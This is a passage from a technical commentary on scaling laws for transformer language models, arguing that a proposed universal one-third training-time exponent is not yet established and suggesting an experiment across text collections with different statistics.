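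The two sets of exponents also describe different losses. Cagnetta and colleagues did not subtract the irreducible loss, and leaving it in lowers the fitted exponent, as noted in the attention paper. If 42 to 57 per cent of the loss were reducible, an exponent of 1/3 for the reducible loss would appear as 0.14 to 0.19, with no change in the exponent between early and late training. But this would not explain why measurements of the text predicted the slopes, or why the curves for different context lengths collapsed onto one.

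The two results also describe different resources. The amount of text limited Cagnetta and colleagues' models, whereas the one-third law describes how long training takes when fresh text is always available. Both limits could apply to the same model, because even with a very sharp softmax, a model cannot use correlations that its data are too scarce to reveal.

In that case the proposed order looks doubtful. When two errors add up, the one with the smaller exponent eventually dominates. If the data grow a thousandfold, an error with exponent 0.2 falls to 25 per cent of its initial value, and one with exponent 1/3 falls to 10 per cent. A data-dependent exponent below 1/3 should therefore appear late in training, not early. The proposal works only if the limit set by the text stops mattering, or if that limit's exponent for the excess loss is at least 1/3. Current estimates of the text's statistics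 suggest an exponent of about 0.19 to 0.24, but they come from different texts and are uncertain.

The proposal does not cover model size, and the evidence there is mixed. At fixed depth, the parameter count N grows roughly as the square of the width w once the embedding is a small part of the model, so the superposition law predicts a size exponent of 1/2. Barkeshli and colleagues' exponents for web text were close to 1/2 under one parametrisation but 0.35 under the other. Their exponents for word pairs and random walks ranged from 0.67 to 2.44.

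Liu and Gore cite this work as support for their view because the random walks contain no power laws, but the exponents it reports are not fixed. Random walks and word pairs may lie outside the class. The hypothesis would then need a rule, stated in advance, for which data belong to the class, and Liu and Gore leave that question open.

The evidence so far supports a time exponent near 1/3 for ordinary transformers that train once through a broad mixture of text. Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer all learned from such mixtures, so their results do not establish that the exponent is independent of the text. A direct test would train one architecture on large text collections with clearly different correlations and entropy curves, using the same learning-rate schedule, and fit the excess loss separately for early and late training. If Liu and Gore's proposal is right, the early exponents will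 differ between collections and the late ones will all approach 1/3.
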